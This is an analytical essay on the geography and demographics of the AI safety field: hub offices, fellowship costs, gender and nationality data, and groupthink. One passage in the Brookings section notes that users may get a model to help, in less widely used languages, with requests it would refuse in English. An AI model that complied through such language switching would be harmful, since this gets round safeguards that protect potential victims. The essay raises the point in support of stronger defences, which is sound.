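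The best evidence on careers comes from Cape Town, though the numbers are small. AI Safety South Africa ran the city's cooperative AI fellowship with three operations staff. More than 1,000 people applied, and the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the ten fellows came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, 46% of it for stipends. It also says that the group's founder, Leo Hyams, has helped at least ten people decide to move into AI safety. They include a software engineer at BlueDot and a MATS fellow, so at least some went on to organisations based in London or California.

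Cape Town may be able to keep more of its researchers because it also has a public university with its own AI safety programme. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is at the University of Cape Town and belongs to a network of labs at African public universities (IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*). The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* lists doctoral and research assistant positions in AI safety, which are fairly junior but give local graduates a way to work in the field without leaving the country.

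### The case for more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* calls for shared offices in more cities that already have many tech workers. It lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal among the cities without one. Each office would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote staff, and serve as a base for local groups and events.

The post's main argument is that a local office would help experienced people whose families or homes make it hard to leave their city. It would let them meet people in the field before giving up a job, and might eventually lead to work nearby. This is plausible given how much moving costs, and a local programme can also fit around a job. Sydney AI Safety, for example, designed a fellowship in early 2026 around Saturdays, with an optional weekday.

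An office could also help people start organisations where they already live, though the evidence comes mostly from established hubs. In the winter of 2024–25, 11 new organisations took part in Catalyze Impact's London programme, which was open to founders from anywhere in the world. Catalyze thanked LISA's staff for their help, so a shared office may well make it easier to start an organisation. But the founders went to London, and no comparable group of organisations has yet come out of the offices in Toronto or Singapore.

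Finally, the post argues that several hubs would produce a wider range of ideas than one, citing differences between the British and Californian communities. Singapore's fellowship seems to reach different people. Its mentors include researchers from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities, as well as Oxford. Fellows might not meet these researchers in Berkeley, though this doesn't show that the fellows' own research will be better.

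### Founders, users and the risk of dividing the field

The post also lists four objections: good founders are scarce, an office needs users before it makes sense, offices cost money, and new hubs could take people away from places where they do better work.

Founders are scarce even in San Francisco. When Chen proposed a hub there, the usual response was "I really hope somebody else does it" (Mox). San Francisco has the most AI safety jobs of any city, so founders will presumably be even harder to find in Denver. Anyone able to run a good office could probably also run a fellowship or join an understaffed nonprofit, so founding an office means giving up other work they could have done.

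Sometimes, though, a modest grant can free a founder to build an organisation. In Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance*, the founder of a new African organisation asks for $27,800 to cover six months of living expenses. The founder says the main constraint is having to split their time between building the organisation and paid consulting. Here the problem is partly a lack of money, which funders can fix more easily than a lack of talent.

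The first users of the Toronto and Singapore offices already lived nearby, but there may not be enough such people to fill offices in many more cities. Remote-tagged employers had 19% of the open roles on the 80,000 Hours list. If 19% of the field's 1,100 full-time equivalents worked remotely, and none of them lived in a hub, about 210 people would need desks, enough to fill seven offices the size of Toronto's. Many remote workers do live in hubs, so most new offices would have to rely heavily on students and career-changers. One reader of the post thought a hub in Boston was long overdue but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum. It seems best to start with meetings, which need no lease, and rent an office once there are enough regulars to fill it.

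The effect on existing hubs depends on who uses the new office. If a software engineer in Toronto would never have moved to Berkeley, the field gains a researcher without taking one from Berkeley. If the office persuades someone to leave Berkeley, the field may lose some of the benefit of having that person near colleagues. This loss is hard to measure because the best-known estimate of how much researchers gain from large clusters has serious errors, but some people in the field think distance matters a great deal. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who lives with two of the people behind Mox, argued in a comment on Mox's fundraising page that Constellation should move across the bay from Berkeley to San Francisco to be nearer the AI companies. If even that distance matters, an office in Atlanta is a poor substitute for moving to the Bay Area and should be for people who can't move there.

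### How many people must an office bring in?

One way to compare an office with a fellowship is to estimate how much each costs per extra person it brings into full-time safety work. The example below uses the Toronto grant of $250,087 and Cape Town's cost of $20,500 per fellow. The grant would have paid for about 12 Cape Town fellows.

Nobody has measured how many fellows enter the field *because of* a fellowship, so the shares in the first column are assumptions.

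| Fellows who enter because of the fellowship | Cost per extra entrant | Extra entrants the office must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $205,000 | 2 |
| 30% | $68,333 | 4 |
| 60% | $34,167 | 8 |

The last column divides the Toronto grant by the cost per entrant and rounds up to a whole number. If the fellowship is very effective, the office has to bring in eight people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field to match it, which is a lot for a place with about 30 users. If the fellowship mostly selects people who were going to enter anyway, the office needs only two.

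Cape Town is a cheap place to run a fellowship. If a fellowship in Berkeley cost twice as much per fellow, an office would need only four extra entrants to match it at the 60% rate. The $20,500 may also leave out some of the cost of running AI Safety South Africa, which had $117,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy. The office's price looks more typical than the fellowship's. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* includes a copy of a grant record for $250,000, which covered a temporary office for Harvard's AI safety group for one year in 2022. Another copied record lists $280,000 for FAR Labs, an office in Berkeley (Longterm Wiki).

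Counts of career-changers can overstate an office's effect. One of those in Trajectory Labs' announcement was also finishing an extension of MATS, so both programmes could count the same person. Such counts also leave out the office's benefit to people already in the field. If 20 of Toronto's 30 users did full-time safety work and the office made each of them 5% more productive, the gain would equal one extra full-time researcher.

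Charging users could reduce the cost to donors. Mox expects to earn $1.4 million in 2026 and spend $1.5 million, which would leave donors to cover $100,000. At the 60% rate, Mox would then need only three extra entrants to match the fellowship. A Toronto office might find paying tenants too, since 121 new AI companies set up in Ontario in the last year, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26*. But the more an office depends on rent from ordinary start-ups, the less it can choose members for their work on safety.

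On these figures, cost is a weaker objection to new hubs than the shortage of founders. A funder could reasonably try an office in a city that already has 20 or 30 likely users, then record how many people started full-time safety work, where they work, and what they would probably have done otherwise. That would be better evidence of the office's effect than the number of events held.

### When does a new cluster last?

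Governments have long tried to create technology clusters in new places. *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) describes one apparent success, the American government's spending on technology during the Space Race. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that the public research of that period returned more than 20% to society and permanently changed where high-tech activity took place.

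Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied 29 disruptive technologies and found that the places that pioneered them kept their advantage for a long time. In machine learning and AI, lower-skill jobs gradually spread while the most valuable work stayed concentrated. If AI safety follows this pattern, a new city could attract training and routine testing long before it attracts the people who choose research directions.

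Muro and colleagues want the government to spread AI activity more widely, so they had reason to choose a successful example, though they note the opposing view that concentration may be best for innovation. Space Race money paid for research itself, on a very large scale, whereas most AI safety offices pay for rooms and events. A closer modern comparison is the network of AI research institutes that the US National Science Foundation began funding in 2020. By 2023 there were 19, each receiving $4–5 million a year for four or five years. One institute's annual funding was 16 to 20 times the Toronto grant. These institutes were too new in 2023 to show whether their clusters would outlast the funding.

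A cluster will probably last if several employers can support people after the first grant ends. A shared office can help those employers find staff, but it can't replace the salaries they pay. Toronto has a large AI industry and an AI safety office, yet the office's full-time safety workers are mostly independent or employed elsewhere. The city may need more time, since the office opened only in 2025.

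### London and its government institute

London already had AI jobs when LISA opened, and DeepMind had been there for 13 years. LISA argued in its strategy that the city had plenty of talent but little community infrastructure. In November 2023, two months after LISA opened, the British government announced what is now the AI Security Institute. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) attributes the United Kingdom's growing influence to this wider group of organisations.

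The institute gives London a second large safety employer. It has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). One of its team leaders is an American who chose it over a tech job in San Francisco after Harvard. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn at most £145,000. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, and some call the job a government "tour of duty". Those who see it that way will eventually leave, but they can do so without leaving London, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that the boom is squeezing local start-ups.

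The institute also attracts people because it can test models before their release, and that access depends partly on the United States. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access to frontier models after a White House hold (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). If a future American government cut off access permanently, the institute would probably find it harder to recruit, even with the same budget. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which gives it another reason to be in London.

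### Have other government institutes done the same?

Many governments have followed Britain in setting up AI safety institutes, but there is little sign that these have created comparable hubs. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia among the founding members of an international network of institutes in 2024. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own. Yet the 80,000 Hours list has no AI safety employer tagged for Asia, Africa or Latin America, so few employers well known to the English-speaking safety community seem to have followed the new institutes there.

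Size is one likely reason. The American institute was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Britain's £360 million (about $480 million) is a multi-year total, but even spread over ten years it would be nearly five times as much per year. An institute with a handful of staff can advise ministers and still have almost no effect on the local job market.

Singapore is the most promising exception. FAR.AI's announcement suggests that government agencies helped attract it to Singapore, mainly as research partners. The government also has a S$1 billion plan for public AI research, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have opened offices there or plan to (EDB's *OpenAI, Nvidia and KPMG among major firms*). Some of those offices may do mostly sales or policy work. But Singapore has more of what made London a hub than Toronto or Cape Town does, with a university, a safety nonprofit and an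 interested government in the same small city.

Established organisations continue to expand in the existing hubs. In 2025 GovAI tried offering shared workspace in a new London office, and it planned a larger presence in Washington. The British institute opened an office in San Francisco to recruit from both sides of the Atlantic. A government institute can also fund work in places where it has no office. The British institute awarded AI Safety South Africa $134,000 for research on evaluations, more than the group received in general support from Open Philanthropy.

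## Does the field's location shape who works in it and what it studies?

Location probably affects who works in AI safety more than what they study. It helps explain why so few people in the field come from Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, but it explains little of the shortage of women, because women are scarce in AI almost everywhere. People in the field share many assumptions, but they seem to pick these up mainly from websites, funders and training programmes that reach people in every city.

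### Who works in AI safety

Nobody has published a census of the field, and the most detailed survey of alignment researchers is more than two years old. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) analysed answers from about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had spent less than two years in the field. Men made up 84% of the sample and outnumbered women about nine to one. These figures are consistent if about 9% were women and the rest identified in another way or did not answer.

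Nearly all the respondents were recruited through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The sample therefore over-represents the forum's readers, and it covers technical researchers but not policy staff.

MATS, the fellowship in Berkeley and London, has newer data on more people, though these people are still trying to enter the field. The table uses the counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and leaves out the roughly two in five applicants who gave no gender.

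| MATS round | Women among applicants | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2026 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across the four rounds, mentors shortlisted 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women, a difference that chance could easily produce. The shortage of women at MATS therefore comes mostly from fewer women applying. The shortage was worse a few years ago. In winter 2023–24, men outnumbered women by 4.6 to one among applicants, four to one among fellows, and 12 to one among mentors.

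Applicants' education is harder to track. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then dropped to 8% in summer 2026, but that round's percentages add up to only 75%, so MATS probably recorded education differently. MATS concludes that applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but its own table does not support this.

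The best available data on country of residence come from the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with AI safety but also includes people who work on global poverty or animal welfare. The movement's 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, with a median age of 31, of whom 69% were men and 26% women. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* reports that 34% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the rest of Europe. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

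Most respondents lived outside the movement's main hubs. About one in eight lived in London (6.7%) or the Bay Area (5.7%). In the older count of the 80,000 Hours job board, San Francisco and London had about two-thirds of the AI safety roles. The survey is a poor sample of would-be safety researchers, but a gap this large suggests that people who might want these jobs are spread across many more places than the jobs are.

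### Separating the effect of place

A field can be unrepresentative because of where it is or because of the kind of work it does. One way to separate these causes is to compare safety staff with other AI workers in the same cities, and then compare those workers with AI workers worldwide. Suppose women are 10% of safety staff, 25% of other AI workers in the same cities and 27% of AI workers worldwide. Of the 17-point gap between safety staff and AI workers worldwide, 15 points are between safety staff and other AI workers in the same cities, so moving the safety jobs to an average city would do little to close the gap.

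No dataset covers all three groups on the same basis, so the real comparison is rough. It works best for gender.

According to WomenTech Network, which cites LinkedIn, women were 26% of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% for other roles. They were 18% of new hires with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which frontier labs give to many researchers and engineers. Worldwide, women's share of LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025 (World Economic Forum, 2025). The share is lower among people who publish AI research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in 92 countries, and 18% were women.

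| Group | Date | Women |
|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors | Winter 2023–24 | 8% |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | 2024 | about 9% |
| MATS fellows | Winter 2023–24 | 20% |
| MATS applicants | Summer 2026 | 31% |
| New "Members of Technical Staff", US | 2025 | 18% |
| New AI hires, US | 2025 | 26% |
| Authors of AI papers, worldwide | 2024 | 18% |
| LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills, worldwide | 2025 | 29% |

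The share of women was much lower among established safety researchers in 2024 than among recent AI hires in the United States, but slightly higher among the newest MATS applicants. Some of that difference is due to timing, because the makeup of a whole field changes more slowly than the makeup of its recent arrivals.

American AI hires are about as male as the world's AI workforce. LinkedIn found that women hold a smaller share of AI jobs than of other jobs in virtually every market it studied, according to The Persistent. HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds* gives the number of countries as 27. A safety field based in Toronto or Singapore would therefore recruit from a similarly male profession. Location may still matter, because the cost and disruption of moving could deter mothers of young children more than most men, but the available figures don't measure this.

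The safety field may be a little less international than the companies around it. Baron's *Two-thirds of Silicon Valley tech workers are foreign-born, new report reveals* puts the foreign-born share of Silicon Valley tech workers at 66%, while about half the fellows at MATS are international. The two figures measure different things, though, because someone born in Delhi who became an American citizen is foreign-born but may not count as international.

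The effective altruism survey gives a stronger hint that the field's social networks also play a part. Only 12.4% of respondents living in the United States had come from another country. Some of the difference from the 66% is to be expected, because this figure covers the whole country, where immigrants are a much smaller share of the population than in Silicon Valley. Still, the movement seems to recruit mostly people who grew up in America, unlike the tech industry next to its Californian offices.

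The gap between Silicon Valley's tech workers and the world's population is much larger. *Silicon Valley runs on Asian tech talent* (Jacobs, 2025) gives the workers' birthplaces from the same regional report. India accounted for 23%, China for 18%, California for 17% and the other American states for 14%, while Asia as a whole accounted for half. That leaves about 16% for foreign-born workers from Europe, Africa, Latin America and everywhere else outside Asia, though Africa alone has nearly a fifth of the world's people. A closer comparison, with AI researchers, also shows a gap for China. In the Carnegie Endowment's count, 57% of the authors at a leading AI conference in 2025 had taken their first degree in China, about three times China's share of Silicon Valley's tech workers.

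Location can explain much of this second gap. People outside the United States need a visa, and many also need money and contacts. The gap may widen, because fewer people are moving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including a drop of 80% in the last year alone. If this continues, the national mix of people already in the Bay Area will matter more to employers there.

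The effect of location on career stage is less clear. Expensive moves and short fellowships favour young people, so the hubs probably make the field younger than it would otherwise be. But the field also doubled or tripled in size in a few years, and a fast-growing field has many newcomers wherever it is. The average age of effective altruists has risen as their movement has aged, from 27 in 2014 to 32 in 2024. In the United States, which has the largest hub, 15.5% of survey respondents were students, compared with 28% in continental Europe. People may study in Europe and then move to America for work, or the American community may simply be older.

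Location may affect the class gap more than any other, but none of the surveys reports parents' income or occupation. The nearest substitute is education. Of the effective altruists who named a university, nearly 80% had attended one in the world's top 200, and nearly 30% had attended one in the top 25. Those universities select for family background as well as ability, and the movement has long recruited on their campuses, so the figures cannot show how many poorer candidates were excluded by the cost of living in a hub.

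### Does membership affect the choice of topics?

There is some evidence that men and women in the field want to study different things. Of the 719 people who applied to two MATS rounds and gave their gender, men were most over-represented among those interested in mechanistic interpretability, and women among those interested in AI governance. Women also showed more interest than men in cooperative AI.

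Training probably explains part of the field's gender imbalance. About 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men, while about 60% of those in the humanities are women. But this doesn't explain why the field recruits from technical disciplines, and a field that recruits mainly programmers will get programmers' ideas about what the problem is. In the AE Studio survey, Berg and colleagues found that men and women differed over whether alignment research needs an engineering background.

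If more women joined the field, research on governance and cooperative AI might therefore grow. Who works in the field would then affect what it studies, but location would contribute only weakly, because it explains so little of the gender gap. Location matters most for nationality, but no comparable breakdown of research interests by nationality exists.

### The charge of groupthink

Critics of the field say that its members think too much alike. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest academic version of this criticism. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

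Ahmed and colleagues look at four practices that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the forums, and chooses a career to reduce AI risk. The student takes a job building language models, reads the community's papers in the evenings, and eventually notices that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and officials think about AI. Each practice strengthens the others, since the people who write the forecasts also judge which research matters and advise newcomers on what to work on.

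This could well produce groupthink, but hardly any of it depends on living near other members. The student could read the forums from Warsaw. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that members are dispersed across tech companies, universities and policy organisations, and see this as a source of influence. Funders can also spread the same assumptions over any distance. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large grants to people and organisations in this community. Until the fund closed later that year, when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, applicants in any country had reason to describe their projects in terms that its staff would like.

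MATS applicants provide a small test of whether living in Berkeley shapes research priorities. In summer 2024, applicants and prospective mentors both preferred research on understanding existing models to research on controlling AI, and both put theoretical work last. The applicants had not yet started the programme, and many lived far from Berkeley. If their priorities already matched the mentors', living in Berkeley can't have been the main reason.

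The complaint about invitation-only surveys is more closely tied to place. In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit on existential risk polled the people they had invited, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The organisers presented the results as the views of leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One critic replied that the guests had been chosen partly because they agreed with a set of views that the critic named after two buildings, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that those views represent about 30% of thinking on the subject.

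The critic also objected that guests had received memos urging more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. In the poll, 73% then favoured giving that problem more resources. The organisers answered that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably responded before reading any. The published answers don't show whether the memos influenced the result. The poll is a reasonable guide to the views of this circle but a bad one to those of the whole field.

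Even within the circle, guests' estimates of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. They agreed more about timing. Half of them chose a date between 2031 and 2036 as the point by which artificial general intelligence was as likely as not. Such agreement could come from social pressure or from people drawing the same conclusion from the same evidence, and a poll cannot show which.

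Researchers may also overestimate how much their colleagues agree. Most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought most others in the field did. They also wrongly thought their colleagues saw safety research and work on more capable AI as incompatible. If people keep quiet because they think they are in the minority, a field can seem more uniform than it is. Someone who talks to many colleagues every week should find it easier to correct such mistakes, unless everyone holds back in those conversations.

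Many of these researchers accept part of the criticism. They generally did not think that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches, and more than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related complaint that researchers who left academia to build their own intellectual world lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. In one co-authorship network, about 83% of links were between two people in the same community, either AI safety or AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination.

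Research outside AI safety is under pressure too. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing Ahmed and colleagues' study. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. If they are right, a safety researcher who moved from a Berkeley nonprofit to a distant computer science department would still face constraints, but different ones.

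### What a uniform field could miss

Shared assumptions might make a field more likely to miss a danger. Suppose ten research groups each have a 30% chance of noticing some neglected danger. If they think independently, the chance that at least one group notices it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If all ten share the same assumptions and so succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%. If they form two independent camps, with the groups in each camp sharing the same assumptions, the chance is 51%.

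The numbers are invented, and real groups are neither fully independent nor identical. But in this example, a second independent community adds 21 percentage points, while an eleventh group with the same outlook as the other ten adds nothing. The benefit of adding another city therefore depends on whether people there would think differently, which is not guaranteed.

In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a project on AI safety and the "global majority", the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. At the opening event, *Globalizing perspectives on AI safety* (2025), contributors from these regions described risks they thought the field neglected.

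Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, said Creole and Indigenous languages are missing from the data used to train AI models, so the models misrepresent Caribbean culture. He also worried about automation in call centres and tourism, which provide many Caribbean jobs, and about relying on foreign AI systems in countries with unstable power and internet connections. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, an Australian master's student of Māori descent, pointed to data centres that use up to 6% of a district's water and accused the field of ignoring present harms. Maia Levy Daniel, who covered Latin America, said Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety".

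Many of these are real problems that AI safety researchers leave out on purpose. A researcher in San Francisco knows that data centres use water but thinks other people should deal with it. Hiring in Suva or Port of Spain would change this only if the new staff also changed what the field counts as its subject. That change might be right, but the disagreement is about priorities, since people in California already know about these problems.

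Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave the best example of a problem the field already cares about but could miss. Criminal networks run scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia with hundreds of thousands of workers, and AI could help them write persuasive messages, clone voices and attack computer systems. Kraprayoon wants people who know how these networks operate to help design tests of whether a model makes such crimes easier. An evaluator in London without that knowledge might test the wrong steps. He also wants developers to strengthen their safeguards in less widely used languages, where users may be able to get a model to help with something it would refuse in English.

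Both proposals serve the field's existing aim of preventing misuse. The scams also cost Americans billions of dollars a year, so a gap in regional knowledge can harm people in the hubs too. Kraprayoon works for a policy organisation that is already part of the field, which shows that such arguments can reach the field even if its jobs stay where they are. People in the field would probably make these arguments more often if more of them spoke the region's languages and knew about the crimes.

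The contributors disagreed with one another about the subject. Grace Chege, of Kenya's ILINA Program, defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from the most advanced AI systems, including current risks that could grow. Many people in Berkeley would accept that definition. Chege was mainly concerned with whether African researchers could take part, since they depend on companies abroad for access to models and often lack computing power, electricity and funding. People outside the hubs hold different views from one another, so recruiting them would not bring the field a single new outlook.

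### What other AI researchers worry about

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers in general. They asked people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the attention given to existential risk does not reflect what most researchers think.

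The 3.4% understates how many had worries close to those of the safety field. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, these come to at most 12%, since some answers counted in more than one category. Malicious use is also partly a safety topic, because safety teams test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

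The question also measures what worries people *most*, so someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could still name misinformation, which they see every day. The final sample included 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, about 4%, and those who replied may have had unusually strong opinions. They answered more than two years ago, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

Even after these allowances, the safety field has different priorities from AI research as a whole. It would have them wherever it was based, since people choose safety jobs because they worry about catastrophes, just as people choose cancer research because they worry about cancer. To show that location affects these priorities, a study would have to find that AI researchers in the hubs worry about different things from AI researchers elsewhere.

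O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents in Britain with the rest and found no substantial differences on any major issue. Views varied more with other characteristics. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). Comparing San Francisco with everywhere else would be more informative, because many AI researchers in Britain have no connection to London's safety organisations.

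About 17% of the sample worked in low- and middle-income countries, though 60% of those respondents were in China or India. In the effective altruism survey, the share was 7%. Both surveys were in English, so they probably understate the share of people outside rich English-speaking countries.

### Do the Bay Area and Britain think differently?

The data offer only modest support for one possible defense of the present hubs, that the field already has two communities with different outlooks. Elsey and Moss found that British effective altruists gave slightly more priority to risks such as AI, relative to global health and similar causes, than American ones did. The difference was about 0.18 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen British effective altruist would favor those risks more than a randomly chosen American one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries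 were identical.

The survey's respondents had all joined the same movement, so large differences between them were unlikely, and the survey had no question about how they would make AI safe. The two communities may differ more in their work than in their beliefs. London has a large government institute that tests models before release by agreement with their developers, while the Bay Area has more independent nonprofits and most of the labs' safety staff. A researcher who moves from one to the other may therefore end up working on something else without changing their opinions.

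The sharpest disagreement among people worried about AI divides organizations even within the same city. *aog's Shortform* describes two influential clusters. One includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Conjecture and Pause AI, whose members think catastrophe is likely and want to stop or pause AI development. The other includes Constellation, METR and Anthropic, whose members develop practical safety techniques and work with AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Constellation are both in Berkeley, while Conjecture is in London. aog adds that most people within each cluster also disagree with one another on many important questions.

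Another reply is that many of the field's risks are the same everywhere. If an AI system helped someone make a dangerous virus, people in Lagos would be no safer than people in London, and a method for preventing it would protect both. This is a good reason not to expect every region to have its own theory of alignment. The argument is weaker for evaluations and safeguards, where language and local knowledge can determine whether a method works, and it hardly applies to policy, which has to fit each country's laws.

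People who meet often can also coordinate faster. A shared test for dangerous abilities is useful only if several organisations adopt it, and they can settle the details more quickly over a few lunches than over a year of conferences. MATS's *Winter 2026* describes daily contact with other fellows and nearby researchers to applicants as a core part of the programme, although some people can take part remotely. The same contact can spread a mistaken assumption just as quickly. Closeness is probably more useful when a group already knows what it needs to build, and variety when nobody yet knows which problem matters.

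### Do diverse or dispersed groups have newer ideas?

Research on science in general suggests that a more diverse workforce helps, though the effects are modest and the research mostly concerns gender and race. *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (Hofstra et al., 2020) analysed the theses of nearly everyone who received an American doctorate between 1977 and 2015. It measured novelty by how often a thesis linked two concepts that nobody had linked before. Students from groups that were under-represented in their subject made more of these new links, but other scholars were less likely to take them up. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang et al., 2022) found that medical papers by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more highly cited than papers by all-male or all-female teams of the same size.

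These findings are correlations and could have other explanations. A student who has overcome obstacles to reach a doctoral programme may be unusually original for other reasons, and better-run laboratories may find it easier to recruit both men and women. An unusual combination of ideas is also not necessarily useful, and safety researchers sometimes need a dull, thorough test more than a new concept. Hofstra and colleagues' second finding may matter most for the field. If established members ignore newcomers' ideas, recruiting people from new places will change who works in the field without much changing its research.

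Lin, Frey and Wu found that teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. That finding concerns distance within teams, and a field could spread out without dividing its teams. Ten researchers who share an office in Cape Town are as close to one another as ten in Berkeley. They do miss out on contact with other groups, but the best-known estimate of the value of that contact has not held up well.

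Together, these studies support having teams that work in one place but include different kinds of people. The Bay Area could have such teams if visas and money kept fewer people out, and so could several smaller hubs. Neither arrangement would ensure independent thinking, since all the teams could still read the same forums and apply to the same funders.

The field's own papers would allow a more direct test of the charge of groupthink. Only about 16% of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 showed a link to the field's known organisations or funders. If these papers cover a narrower range of problems than the rest, that would support the charge. Comparing the unlinked papers written near Berkeley and London with those written elsewhere would then show whether the cause is the community or the place.
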